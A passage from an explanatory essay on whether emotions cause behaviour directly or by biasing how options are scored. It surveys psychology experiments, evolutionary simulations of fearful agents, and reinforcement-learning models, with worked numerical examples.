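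Baumeister and colleagues conclude that "behavior pursues emotion". This is a good objection to the claim that sadness commands helping. But the sadness still matters, because people in a neutral mood could also expect to enjoy helping and yet helped less. A simple scoring rule shows how both can be true:

$$\text{score(help)} = w(e)\times\text{expected lift in mood} - \text{effort}$$

Suppose helping takes 4 units of effort and people expect it to lift their mood by 2 units. The numbers are invented.

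| State | Weight on feeling better | Expected lift | Score | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 1 | 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | Don't help |
| Sad | 3 | 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | Help |
| Sad, mood "frozen" | 3 | 0 | 0 − 4 = −4 | Don't help |

A person's current sadness might increase the weight she gives to feeling better, which is multiplied by how much better she expects an action to make her feel. Alternatively, sadness might leave that weight unchanged and increase the improvement she expects, because a sad person has more room to improve. The experiments don't distinguish these explanations, but in both, sadness influences behaviour by changing how she evaluates her actions.

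The frozen-mood experiments have some weaknesses. Telling people that a pill affects their mood might make them distrust their feelings, as some of Schwarz and Clore's students did when they blamed the soundproof room. The cookie experiment avoids this problem because it changed only what people believed about eating. The experiments also dealt with sadness, distress and anger in a laboratory where nothing urgent was happening, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to an immediate threat, such as a tiger.

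### The 2016 meta-analysis

DeWall, Baumeister and their colleagues then compared tests of current emotion with tests of anticipated emotion in a meta-analysis, *How Often Does Currently Felt Emotion Predict Social Behavior and Judgment?* (2016). Only 22% of the tests of current emotion were statistically significant. There were far fewer tests of anticipated emotion, but 87% of them were significant.

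In *Does Emotion Cause Behavior (Apart from Making People Do Stupid, Destructive Things)?*, Baumeister, DeWall and colleagues describe an earlier, unpublished version of this work. They searched more than 4,000 articles in one leading journal of social psychology and found nearly 400 tests of *mediation*, that is, tests of whether one thing affects another by way of a third. For example, experimenters had found that social rejection makes people more aggressive, and a mediation test can check whether this happens because rejection upsets them.

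Counting significant tests is a poor way to measure an effect, because small studies often miss real effects. Suppose an emotion shifts behaviour by 0.3 standard deviations. An experiment with 30 people in each group would detect this about 21% of the time, while one with 200 in each group would detect it about 85% of the time. Differences in sample size could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between 22% and 87%, but we can't tell from the percentages alone whether they did.

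Mediation tests are also harder to pass than simple comparisons because rejection must upset people and being upset must make them aggressive. If a study had an independent 50% chance of detecting each effect, it would detect both only 25% of the time. A failed test may mean that rejection barely upset anyone.

Researchers probably had different reasons for testing current emotion and anticipated emotion. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that authors, editors or reviewers often thought they had to rule out current emotion before proposing another explanation. Journals would then publish many failed tests of current emotion, because these failures helped the author's argument. Researchers who measure anticipated emotion are more likely to have a theory about it, and may not publish if the test fails.

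The 87% figure gives a misleading impression of how much anticipated emotion affects what people do. Effect sizes are more informative. *Interventions to Engage Affective Forecasting in Health-Related Decision Making* (Ellis, Elwyn and colleagues, 2018) combined 38 studies that changed people's predictions of how a health choice would make them feel. These interventions changed behaviour consistently but only slightly, which suggests that anticipated emotion does affect behaviour.

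Researchers who measure only how bad people feel might also find no overall effect if different effects of the same feeling cancel out. Clore, Schiller and Shaked (2017), in *Affect and Cognition*, argue that the effect of a feeling depends on what it seems to be about. A bad mood could lead someone to judge a stranger harshly if it seems to be about the stranger, or to doubt that harsh judgement if it seems to be about her own thinking.

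### The low figure counts against biased scoring too

The 22% includes tests of judgement as well as behaviour, so it counts against the evaluation-bias view as well as the view that emotions cause behaviour directly. If current emotions mainly affected how people judge their options, tests of judgement should have succeeded more often than tests of behaviour. In the earlier version of the analysis, 18% of the judgement tests and 17% of the behaviour tests succeeded.

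The nearly equal percentages fit poorly with Baumeister's own theory, because they give no sign that current emotion affects judgement more than behaviour. In 2007 he and his colleagues wrote that emotion's influence on thinking was much better documented than its influence on behaviour, citing a review by Schwarz and Clore that devoted half a page out of 27 to behaviour. That imbalance could simply mean that psychologists had studied behaviour less.

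Counting significant results has the same weaknesses for judgement, so the low figure doesn't refute biased scoring. Experiments that make people afraid and then measure their estimates of risk test it more directly, and they find moderate effects. FeldmanHall and Heffner (2022), in *A Generalizable Framework for Assessing the Role of Emotion During Choice*, propose measuring feelings more precisely while people choose and combining these measurements with models of behaviour. This could show whether the weights change when feelings change, which a count cannot show.

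### Fast reactions and flexible tendencies

Defenders of direct causation can reply that Baumeister and colleagues exclude the best cases for it by classing them as automatic affect instead of emotion. Someone who leaps away from a snake reacts before she can consciously feel fear, but many researchers would still call her reaction fear. Baumeister and colleagues accept that automatic affect can guide behaviour directly, by activating a general tendency to approach or avoid. If automatic affect counts as emotion, they already accept a limited form of direct causation.

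Their evidence for this part of the theory is thin, and they admit they found less than they expected. In one experiment they cite, by Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, people saw angry or happy faces too briefly to notice them. Those who saw angry faces poured and drank less of a tasty drink, although they reported no change in how they felt. The angry faces could have directly made people avoid the drink, or they could have lowered its score by making it seem less attractive.

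Another reply addresses the objection that emotions are too vague to cause particular actions. Frijda's action tendencies never had to specify a movement. One such tendency is to avoid harm, which people can do in ways as different as selling shares, checking the weather and running away. In Cosmides and Tooby's account, fear can likewise lead to hiding, flight, self-defence or immobility, depending on the threat.

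This answers the objection, but the agent still needs scores to choose among the ways of satisfying a tendency. The claim of direct causation is then only that the emotion sets the general aim. Baumeister and colleagues can accept this for approach and avoidance, so the two sides are closer than their slogans make them seem. They still disagree about whether a strong enough reason to stay would override the aim.

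### Moors: emotional behaviour without an emotional cause

The psychologist Agnes Moors goes further than Baumeister and denies that emotional behaviour needs a special emotional cause. Psychologists often distinguish *stimulus-driven* processes, in which a situation triggers a response through an innate or learned link, from *goal-directed* processes, in which the agent weighs the expected outcomes of its options. They commonly assume that stimulus-driven processes are fast and explain emotional behaviour, while goal-directed processes are slow and explain deliberate choices. Moors argues that weighing outcomes can also be fast and automatic, so it can produce emotional behaviour too.

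A driver might shout at someone who has cut in front of him. On Moors's account, he shouts because shouting seems, at that moment, to offer the best chance of getting something he wants, such as respect, and carries little risk while he is in his car. If the other driver gets out and is twice his size, shouting has a worse expected outcome, and the first driver may stop. For Moors, this weighing of outcomes explains the behaviour without anger as a separate cause.

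The frozen-mood experiments fit her account well, because people stopped helping, eating or retaliating when they no longer expected to feel better. The account can also explain harmful behaviour, since people can have mistaken expectations or value immediate relief too much. But researchers can explain any behaviour this way if they can always suggest another goal after the fact. To test the account, they have to measure what people want and expect before they act, or change the value of an outcome, as in the lever-pressing experiments.

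Moors's account and the evaluation-bias view both explain emotional behaviour by how an agent scores its possible actions. They differ over whether an emotional state independently changes the scores. The best evidence that it does comes from incidental emotions. In Johnson and Tversky's experiment, for example, sadness caused by a newspaper story raised people's estimates of unrelated dangers.

Moors could reply that sadness gave participants a new goal or different beliefs, which they then weighed in the ordinary way. But if the sadness persisted after the story and changed those beliefs, it acted as emotions do on the evaluation-bias view. Clore and Huntsinger describe such feelings as representations of value. A researcher could compare the two accounts by measuring people's goals and expectations in detail, then checking whether their emotional state still helps predict their choices.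 Even if it doesn't, the emotion may have changed those goals and expectations earlier, so the researcher would also need to vary the emotion and track when the goals and expectations each change.

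## 2001 to 2019: emotional scoring in simulated evolution

A programmer can give simulated animals an emotional state, let them breed for hundreds of generations, and then examine how the state affects their choices. They can also simulate a population without fear to find out what fear does for the animals, which an experimenter can't do with people.

An *evolutionary algorithm* starts with a population of candidates. It usually scores them with a *fitness function*, keeps the ones that score well, and makes new candidates by copying the survivors with small random changes, called mutations. Emotional scoring can enter this process in two places.

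In the *outer loop*, the candidates are whole agents. Over many generations, evolution changes what frightens them and what fear makes them care about, but no agent changes its own genes. In the *inner loop*, the candidates are strategies inside one agent. The agent varies these strategies and keeps the best ones during its lifetime. Its emotional state changes the weights in the fitness function, so fear affects both which strategy the agent uses now and which strategies it will still have once it has calmed down.

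### Fear and anger without a fitness function

In 2001, Scheutz's *The Evolution of Simple Affective States in Multi-Agent Environments* simulated agents wandering around a surface with food, water, obstacles and other agents. An agent died if it ran out of energy or water, or collided with an obstacle or another agent. Agents that lived long enough reproduced, and those with more energy had more offspring. Scheutz used no fitness function, because the experimenter would have to decide in advance what counts as doing well, and this could bias what evolves.

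Each agent computed a force towards or away from every kind of object and moved in the direction of the sum. A *gain* set the strength of each force. In simplified form, the gain for objects of kind $i$ was

$$g_i = b_i + c_i\,a_i$$

Here $b_i$ is a fixed base level, $a_i$ is the activity of one unit in a small neural network, and $c_i$ is a weight that offspring can inherit. For food and water, $a_i$ depends on how low the agent's energy or water is, so it works like hunger or thirst. For obstacles and other agents, $a_i$ rises whenever an alarm signals an imminent collision, then gradually falls. One near miss has little effect, but several in a row produce a state that lasts for a while.

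If $c_i$ is negative, this state pushes the agent away from the objects, and Scheutz calls it "fear". If $c_i$ is positive, it pushes the agent towards them, and he calls it "anger". The gain corresponds to the weight $w_i(e)$ in the scoring formula, although these agents never compare a list of options. The alarm also triggers a reflex that moves the agent away from the object, so the same signal directly causes one movement and biases later ones.

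Scheutz gave all the agents hunger and thirst from the start and let only the weights for obstacles and other agents mutate. He ran the simulation 20 times, each time with 20 agents and 30 obstacles, for the equivalent of 400 to 500 generations. In 12 runs every agent died. The other eight ended with these groups:

| Survivors | Average weight for obstacles | Average weight for other agents | Scheutz's labels |
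| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.41 | Fear of agents |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.31 | Anger at obstacles |
| 7 | 0.00 | −0.01 | Neither |
| 12 | −0.43 | 0.68 | Fear of obstacles, anger at agents |
| 13 | −0.09 | 0.16 | Neither |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.51 | Anger at agents |
| 18 | 0.11 | −0.61 | Fear of agents |
| 23 | −0.56 | −0.79 | Fear of both |

The largest group feared both obstacles and other agents. Scheutz reports that the number of survivors had a correlation of 0.79 with how strongly they avoided other agents and −0.97 with their attraction to obstacles. These correlations are weak evidence because only four groups had a negative weight for other agents and only three had a positive weight for obstacles, so a single extra run could change either correlation a lot.

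He concludes that such states are likely to evolve if the agents have the parts needed to implement them. For comparison, he mentions that agents with none of these states and no mutation survived in about one run out of 20. But those agents lacked hunger and thirst too, so the comparison doesn't show what fear or anger added. A better control would keep hunger and thirst but hold the weights for fear and anger at zero. Two of the eight surviving groups ended up with weights close to zero anyway.

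The labels depend on a cut-off of roughly 0.5 in either direction. Scheutz admits that this is highly problematic and that it may be better to speak of degrees of influence.

### Fish with one dominant state

In 2013, biologists at the University of Bergen simulated the evolution of fish that eat plankton in open water. The brighter light near the surface helps a fish see its food but also helps predators see the fish. The plankton move up at night and down during the day, so a fish has to keep changing depth to stay fed. In the model, each fish turns perception into action in five steps.

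1. It perceives food, other fish, light and predators, as well as how full its stomach is and how heavy it is.
2. Its genes determine how strongly it responds to each signal. Two genes set the shape of each response curve, so one fish may respond to a little food and another only to a lot.
3. The responses add up to a level of hunger and a level of fear. Four more genes adjust the balance between the two as the fish grows. The stronger one becomes the fish's *global organismic state*, which is the single state that controls it for the moment.
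4. This state directs the fish's attention. A hungry fish attends to food and competitors, and a frightened one attends to light and to other fish it could hide among.
5. The fish uses its responses to these signals to decide whether to stay at its present depth or move up or down.

In the scoring formula, fear sets the weights on food and competitors to zero and adds weights on darkness and company, rather than doubling the weight on danger. This is close to de Sousa's idea that emotions control which facts an agent considers. It also means that a fish can't balance its needs the way the animal in the foraging example did when it was both afraid and hungry. While a fish is hungry, it largely ignores danger.

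When a school of predators attacked late in one simulation, almost all the females became afraid and moved down, and few of them died. The males stayed hungry and kept feeding, and the predators killed many of them. Females preferred larger mates, so males had evolved to grow faster by taking more risks. Selection for reproductive success had shaped when each sex became afraid, and for males that success was worth a high risk of death.

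The fish also evolved differences that nobody had designed. Frightened fish nearly all responded to light and company in the same way, but hungry fish varied. One population had four types, which differed in how they responded to food and how much they avoided competitors. Each type made up between a fifth and a third of the hungry fish. Those that avoided competitors did best in generations when food was scarce, while those that ignored competitors did best when both food and predators were plentiful. No type took over, because each competed most with its own kind and so did worse as it became more common.

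Other models of animal behaviour find the best policy by calculating the long-term consequences of feeding and hiding. The Bergen fish instead responded to what was near them and sometimes made mistakes, but they moved up and down each day in much the same general pattern as those models predict. This supports the claim that an inherited emotional weight can replace a calculation the animal couldn't do. It doesn't show that a dominant emotional state is better than other ways of achieving this, because every fish had one and only the details could evolve.

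### Fish that predict their own arousal

Budaev, Giske and Eliassen (2018) developed the fish into AHA (Adapted Heuristics and Architecture), a more general design for simulated animals. AHA agents have several states, such as hunger, fear and a reproductive drive, and again only one controls the agent at a time. The strength of that state is the agent's arousal. At the next time step, the agent perceives signals unrelated to the state more weakly, so a very frightened fish barely notices food.

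A new state takes over only if it is stronger than the current one by some margin. The margin is large when arousal is low, which stops the agent from switching back and forth between two weak needs. It is small when arousal is high, so a very hungry fish can quickly switch to fear when a predator appears. Arousal also fades if nothing renews it, which keeps the agent from getting stuck in one state.

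AHA allows two quite different links between the state and the action. In the simplest version, the state dictates the action, so a hungry fish that sees food eats the nearest item. This is direct causation. In the other version, the fish considers each action available to it, predicts how aroused it would be afterwards, and picks the action with the lowest prediction:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\min_c\; \hat{G}(c)$$

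Here $\hat{G}(c)$ is the unpleasant arousal the fish expects after action $c$. The fish predicts this by running the imagined result through the same genes that produce its actual emotions. A frightened fish might swim down because it predicts strong fear if it stays where it is and weaker fear in the darker water below.

Here, an anticipated emotion serves as the entire score for an action. Budaev and colleagues argue that this greatly simplifies the decision, because the fish only has to compare a few internal quantities instead of every feature of its surroundings. Natural selection sets how much each feature should matter, which is the difficult part. They use "elementary self-awareness" to mean the agent's ability to assess its own internal state and use the result to choose an action.

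They tested the version with predictions in one run of 10,000 fish over 100 generations. After about 50 generations the fish were eating more than 80% of the available food, and predators were catching fewer of them. But *Initial simulation results for Model R1* reports that, in the same model, the number of fish alive at the end of each generation fell until about generation 60 and started to rise only after generation 80. The fish may not have been getting worse, since the experimenters lengthened the life cycle from 168 time steps to 560 as evolution went on. The food also didn't grow back within a generation, and the fish ate most of it in the first half of their lives, so they had little left for the second half.

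Budaev and colleagues fairly describe the run as an illustration. It shows that fish choosing by predicted arousal can evolve to feed and avoid predators, but not that they do better than fish whose state dictates the action, because the run included no fish of that second kind. AHA could be a good way to test the two views, because it can implement both. Scheutz argued that designs should be compared by letting them compete in the same environment, since agents that do well on their own may do badly alongside other kinds.

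### An affective state nobody designed

In all these simulations, the programmer decided in advance to include something like fear. *Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication* (Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf, 2021) followed up an accidental discovery from 2010, in which something like affect evolved without the programmer having provided for it.

Their agents had two nostrils, two motors and a small neural network whose connections all started at zero. Plants gave off scent A and scent B in the ratio 1 to 2, and predators gave off the same scents in the ratio 2 to 1, so telling them apart took some processing. The first generation had 18 agents, and each agent went through 12 tests. Its fitness was

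$$\text{fitness} = \text{energy at death} \times \text{survival time}$$

averaged over the tests. Nothing in this formula refers to an emotion.

In the fittest agent that evolved, network activity oscillated faster near a plant than near a predator. In the earlier work, fast oscillations had made it easier for the network to switch between responses, and slow ones had made it harder. This is useful because an agent that is eating should be able to react quickly to a predator, while one that is fleeing shouldn't stop for food. The oscillations therefore affect how firmly the agent sticks to its selected response, which is the last of the four steps from situation to action.

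Hesp and colleagues regard the oscillations as a basic form of positive and negative affect. The oscillations may be closer to the quick, automatic affect in Baumeister's theory than to a lasting state such as fear, because they depend on what the agent can smell at the time. Still, the result shows that evolution can produce something that resembles affect when the fitness function rewards only energy and survival. In their next experiment, Hesp and colleagues put two agents together, hoping they would use the oscillations to signal danger or food, but the agents developed a simpler way of communicating through their movements.

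### Evolving what counts as a reward

The agents described so far inherited fixed responses and learned nothing during their lives. Many other artificial agents learn by trying actions and receiving a *reward*, a number that tells them how good the immediate result was. They use these rewards to estimate each action's *value*, the total reward they can expect if they take it. Normally a programmer decides what the agent finds rewarding. Damoulas (2004) tried to have this evolve instead, in *Evolving A Sense Of Valency*, a master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh.

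His agents had one or two drives, comparable to a need for energy, with ten levels from 0.1 to 1.0. Each action raised or lowered a drive, and the agent's task was to keep its drives satisfied. Damoulas tried three designs:

- Evolution set the rewards, and each agent learned the values of its actions from them.
- Evolution set the values of the actions directly, and the agents learned nothing.
- Evolution set the connections of a small neural network that computed the rewards, and the agents learned from these.

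When each action kept the same effect, agents of all three designs evolved to treat helpful actions as good and harmful ones as bad. When Damoulas then made the environment unstable by changing what the actions did, only the two designs with learning could adapt.

Evolution works better when agents inherit a liking for certain results and learn which actions produce them. Suppose action X raises energy and action Y lowers it, and then the two swap effects. An agent that inherited a liking for *rising energy* is no longer rewarded for X and learns to prefer Y within its own lifetime. An agent that inherited a liking for *X* keeps choosing X, as do its descendants until mutation and selection change the inherited value.

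An evolved reward of this kind marks results as good or bad, but it isn't an emotional state, because it doesn't last or change how much weight the agent gives anything else. Later researchers added moods to learning agents. Damoulas also found that the rewards his agents evolved depended strongly on the fitness function he had chosen, so a mistake in that function would carry over into those rewards.

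### One agent that evolves its own strategies

In the inner loop, an agent keeps a small population of strategies, scores them according to its current emotional state, and uses the scores both to act and to decide which strategies to keep. A simple version looks like this:

```
strategies = an initial set
repeat:
    e = current emotional state
    for each strategy c:
        predict food(c) and loss(c)
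        score(c) = h(e) * food(c) - f(e) * loss(c)
    act on the strategy with the highest score
    keep the two strategies with the highest scores
    add altered copies of those two
    update e in the light of what happened
```

As in the foraging example, the agent gives food a weight $h$ and expected loss a weight $f$. Both are 1 when the agent is calm, and fear raises $f$ to 2. Strategy A is the open field from that example, and B is cover. Suppose the agent also has strategies C, foraging near the edge of the field, and D, hardly going out at all.

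| Strategy | Food | Expected loss | Calm score | Frightened score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A calm agent acts on strategy A and keeps A and C, while a frightened agent acts on B or D, which are equally good, and keeps B and D. So far this is ordinary evaluation bias. But when the fear passes and the agent's weights return to normal, A would again be its best strategy, and the agent no longer has it.

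In the inner loop, a passing emotion can have a lasting effect. An agent that only chooses between fixed options doesn't have this problem, because its options are still available after the emotion passes.

How long the effect lasts depends on how easily the agent can find A again. Suppose an altered copy of a strategy can only be one of its neighbours in the order D, B, C, A. After the scare, copying B produces C, which the agent uses in its next calm generation. Copying C then produces A for the generation after that. If the agent stays calm, it has lost only half a point in one generation. But if it is frightened every other generation, A always reappears in a frightened generation, gets the lowest score and is removed again, so the agent keeps rediscovering its best calm strategy without ever using it. The agent could lose A for much longer if the strategies between B and A scored badly,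 because selection would remove them before copying them could produce A.

If the danger has really grown and stays high, the agent is right to forget A. Losing A is a mistake only if the fear lasts long enough to change the population of strategies but the danger doesn't last long enough to justify the change.

### Getting the lost strategy back

The obvious remedy is for the agent to keep an archive of strategies it has stopped using. The archive should include each strategy's predicted food and loss as well as its score, because the score depends on the agent's emotional state at the time of the calculation. The agent can then recalculate the scores whenever its state changes.

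The archive doesn't have to contain every strategy. Of these four, A is best when $f/h$ is below 4/3, B is best between 4/3 and 2, and D is best above 2. C is never better than all the others, since it ties with A and B at a ratio of exactly 4/3 and at least one of them beats it at every other ratio. The agent could therefore discard C without losing its best option in any emotional state, even though C comes second when the agent is calm. C might still be worth keeping because it is a stepping stone to A.

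Slower selection can also help, but it matters what the agent slows down. If it discards one strategy per generation instead of two, a single scare still removes A, because A has the lowest frightened score. A better method is to let current fear decide which strategy to use and let average weights decide which strategies to keep. If the agent is frightened a quarter of the time, its average weight on loss is 1.25, and the scores are:

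| Strategy | Score with average weights |
| --- | --- |
| A | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| B | 4 − 1.25 = 2.75 |
| C | 6 − 3.125 = 2.875 |
| D | 2 − 0 = 2 |

The agent keeps A and C. It could still act on B in the generation when the scare begins, but it then discards B and may not have it for the next scare. This is less of a problem if the agent can keep three strategies. Averaging stops protecting A once the agent is frightened more than a third of the time, because the average weight on loss is then above 4/3.

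Rescoring the surviving strategies after each change of state also keeps the agent from comparing scores made in different states. Suppose the agent has become calm but still has B's frightened score of 2 on record. It then tries a new strategy with 3 units of food and an expected loss of 0.8, which has a calm score of 2.2. The agent would prefer this strategy to B, although B's calm score is 3. Rescoring prevents this mistake, but it can't restore a strategy the agent has deleted, so it works best with an archive.

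### The EMOTIONAL algorithm

*Towards intrinsic autonomy through evolutionary computation* (2019) introduces EMOTIONAL (EMbodied Open-ended evoluTIONary ALgorithm), which comes close to the inner loop. The algorithm evolves the behaviour of a single simulated robot while the robot keeps running, without an explicit goal or fitness function.

The robot has a queue of up to 100 controllers, small neural networks that drive it one at a time. It loses energy constantly, and faster movement uses more. Eating a fruit restores some energy, while eating poison drains a lot. When the energy runs out, the controller "dies" and another takes over from the same spot with a full supply. Once the queue is full, each new controller is a mixture of two random controllers from the queue, with occasional mutations.

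The algorithm selects controllers by copying them. Every 90 seconds, it adds a copy of the current controller to the queue and removes the oldest one. A controller that keeps the robot going for 15 minutes leaves ten copies, a tenth of the queue, while one that fails within 90 seconds leaves none. Controllers that find fruit and avoid poison gradually take over, without the algorithm calculating a score. In ten test runs with a fixed arrangement of fruit and poison, the robot learned to collect fruit and picked up fewer than two poisons on average.

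EMOTIONAL involves emotion only in its acronym. The robot has no state like fear that lasts for a while and changes how it compares controllers. The controller can sense the robot's energy level, which resembles hunger, so a network could in principle evolve to behave differently when energy is low. But low energy doesn't change the rule by which controllers spread through the queue. EMOTIONAL would be an example of emotional scoring only if the robot's state affected that rule, for instance if cautious controllers were copied more often after the robot ate poison.

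The algorithm does let one agent evolve its own behaviour without stopping to test each candidate from the same starting point. However, lost variety can be hard to recover. In one experiment, the robot spent 30 hours in a room with only fruit. The experimenters then introduced poison, at two poisons for every three fruits. Over the next 28 hours, the robot became only slightly better at avoiding poison. The controllers in the queue had become so similar that almost anything new had to come from mutation, which was rare. An agent whose strategies had all become cautious during a long period of fear could have the same difficulty becoming bold again.

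### When an agent scores strategies by how they make it feel

A designer might want to avoid the work of predicting food and loss by scoring each strategy on the emotion it produces. Luís Macedo and Amílcar Cardoso's planner does something like this (AISB, 2004). It can record the emotions that followed each past task and use their intensity to estimate the utility of new plans. In their example, the record of a truck journey that ended in a crash includes anger and surprise, both at 0.7.

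This works as long as bad outcomes reliably produce bad emotions. An agent that varies its own strategies may find one that leads to bad outcomes without producing bad emotions. Suppose a foraging animal can either look up often for predators or never look up. Looking up takes time away from feeding, and the animal is frightened whenever it sees a predator.

| Strategy | Food | Actual expected loss | Fear produced | Food minus fear | Food minus actual loss |
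| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look up often | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Never look up | 8 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

An animal that tries to maximize its food minus its fear stops looking for predators, since those it never sees can't frighten it. It then feels better but is in much more danger. People can do something similar when they avoid opening a bill. The problem arises when an agent tries to improve the emotion itself. The evaluation-bias formula doesn't have this problem in the same form, because there fear changes how much a predicted loss counts, and reducing the fear isn't itself a benefit.

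AHA fish do choose by expected emotion, so they face this risk too. A mutation that made a fish insensitive to predators would make it predict low fear everywhere, so it would score even dangerous options highly and soon be eaten. Selection would remove the mutation because the experimenters bred from the fish that survived and grew. If they had bred from the calmest fish, the mutation would have spread. Hesp and colleagues' fitness function avoided the same problem by including only energy and survival time.

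An independent criterion guarantees only that the agent can't score well just by changing how it feels. The result can still be bad for the agent. The male fish in the 2013 model were well adapted by the standard of reproduction, and that adaptation got many of them killed.

An agent that runs only an inner loop doesn't have generations of selection to correct its emotions. Its designer has to supply a measure that the emotions can't affect, such as energy or physical damage, and use it to decide which strategies the agent keeps. In the same AISB proceedings, Colin Johnson describes how engineers handle a similar problem with *hardware interlocks*. An interlock on a radiotherapy machine shuts the machine down if there is too much radiation, whatever the main control program is doing. It measures the radiation with its own sensor, so a fault in the program's sensors can't disable it.

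Johnson suggests that somatic markers may involve the body for a similar reason, since a bodily reaction to a few simple danger signals could work even when the rest of the mind has misjudged the situation. This is speculation, and the experiments on people with reduced bodily feedback don't support it much. The idea is sound as engineering advice, but an interlock is a command, so it can stop the agent without helping it choose what to do next.

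## 2012 to 2024: emotional scoring in learning and planning

Many artificial agents learn from a reward that comes from outside their emotions. A *reinforcement learning* agent repeats a loop in which it observes its state, takes an action, receives a reward, arrives in a new state, and corrects its estimate of the action's value. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* gives a common rule for the correction:

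$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get. The term in square brackets is the *prediction error*, or how much better things went than the agent expected. Suppose the agent values an action at 4, takes it, receives a reward of 6, and values the best action in its new state at 5. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the prediction error is 6 + 4.5 − 4 = 6.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the action's value rises to 4.65.

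An emotion could affect this loop by adding something to an action's value, stopping the agent from looking further ahead, changing how large a reward seems, or changing how closely the agent's choices follow its action values. Researchers have modeled each effect. They fitted the first three models to people's choices and tested the fourth in a simulation.

### Acting for rewards and holding still for punishments

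Animals tend to approach and act when they expect a reward, and to hold still when they expect a punishment. Psychologists call such responses *Pavlovian* when the expectation triggers them whether or not they help. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) designed a task in which these responses help only half the time.

On each trial, 47 adults saw one of four abstract images. A circle then appeared on one side of the screen, and they could either press a key to show which side it was on or do nothing. Two of the images meant they could win £1, and the other two meant they could lose £1. In each pair, the right response was to press a key for one image and do nothing for the other. The right response brought the better outcome 80% of the time, and the wrong response brought it 20% of the time. People had 240 trials to learn the right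 response to each image.

They learned equally well from wins and losses overall. But they were better at learning to press when they could win than when they could lose, and better at learning to hold still when they could lose than when they could win. Of the six models that Guitart-Masip and colleagues compared, the best one scored the two responses like this:

$$W(\text{press}) = Q(\text{press}) + b + \pi V$$

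$$W(\text{hold still}) = Q(\text{hold still})$$

The $Q$ terms are what the person has learned about each response. The constant $b$ is a general preference for pressing, which people showed from the start. $V$ is the average outcome the person has learned to expect after the image, and $\pi$ sets how much that expectation encourages or discourages pressing.

To see what the extra terms do, suppose $b$ is 0.2, $\pi$ is 0.5, and someone who nearly always responds correctly has learned the true average outcomes. $V$ is then 0.8 for the images that can bring a win and −0.2 for those that can bring a loss.

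| Right response | Score for pressing | Score for holding still | Lead of the right response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press to win | 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Press to avoid losing | −0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hold still to avoid losing | −0.8 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hold still to win | 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Without the extra terms, the right response would lead by 0.6 in every row. In the last row, as the person gets better at holding still, she expects more reward from the image, which makes her more inclined to press. Two people in the experiment got more than 80% right on the other three images but hardly ever managed to hold still for a reward.

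Expecting a reward biases people toward pressing, but they can learn to overcome this bias and hold still when that earns the reward. Of the 47 participants, 26 met a strict standard that included getting at least 80% right for every image in the second half of the experiment. The bias still resembles a command in one way, because $\pi V$ is the same whatever pressing would earn.

$V$ is the learned valence of an image, not a lasting emotional state such as fear, so it is closer to what Baumeister calls automatic affect. To connect it with emotional states, an experimenter has to change someone's state and measure whether the bias changes. *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* (2016) used the same kind of task and found that stress interfered with learning to act. This fits the idea that a bad state favours holding still, but stress might have reduced the general preference for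 pressing or slowed the learning of $Q$ instead of changing $\pi V$.

The basic pattern appeared again when the punishment was a painful shock. In *The Neural Correlates of Individual Differences in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people tried to win money and avoid shocks. They did best when they had to press to win (81.1% correct) and worst when they had to hold still to win (65.1%).

A good cue makes people more likely to act, and acting on a cue may also make it seem better. In a 2026 study of obsessive-compulsive disorder, *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, people learned what to do for each image and then chose between images. They preferred images that had required an action, and the difference in outcomes didn't explain this preference.

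### Plans that pass through a large loss

Evans's search hypothesis was that emotions limit how far an agent searches through the consequences of its actions. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues measured something similar in people planning a series of moves.

The 46 participants moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed amount of money. Most moves won 140 or 20 pence or lost 20 pence, but a few lost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on which of three groups the participant was in. The participants first had to learn the layout well enough to reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts. Then they planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible. There are 8 possible sequences of three moves and 256 of eight, so most people could not have considered all the longer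 ones.

A simplified version of the researchers' model values a move like this:

$$Q(s,a) = r + (1-p)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

At each step, there is a probability $p$ that the person stops looking ahead and treats the rest of the plan as worth nothing. The model has one stopping probability for large losses, $p_L$, and another for all other moves, $p_0$. If large losses make people prune their plans, $p_L$ should be higher than $p_0$.

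Suppose one plan loses 70 and then wins 140, while another wins 20 twice. The first earns 70 in total and the second earns 40. If $p_0$ is 0.1 and $p_L$ is 0.4, the scores are:

- Through the large loss: −70 + 0.6 × 140 = 14
- Around it: 20 + 0.9 × 20 = 38

The person chooses the worse plan because she often stops before reaching the 140. If $p_L$ were also 0.1, the first plan would score 56 and she would choose it.

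In the experiment, $p_L$ was higher than $p_0$ for 40 of the 46 people. A model in which people considered every sequence predicted 77% of their choices. The researchers' best model, which included pruning, predicted 91%.

People might also avoid these plans because a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which economists call *loss aversion*. They would then consider the whole plan but give the loss too much weight. For a loss of 100 followed by a win of 140 to seem as bad as the loss alone, the 100 would have to count as 240. Huys and colleagues estimated that people gave the largest losses only about 1.4 times the weight of the largest win. Pruning improved the model even after they allowed for this difference.

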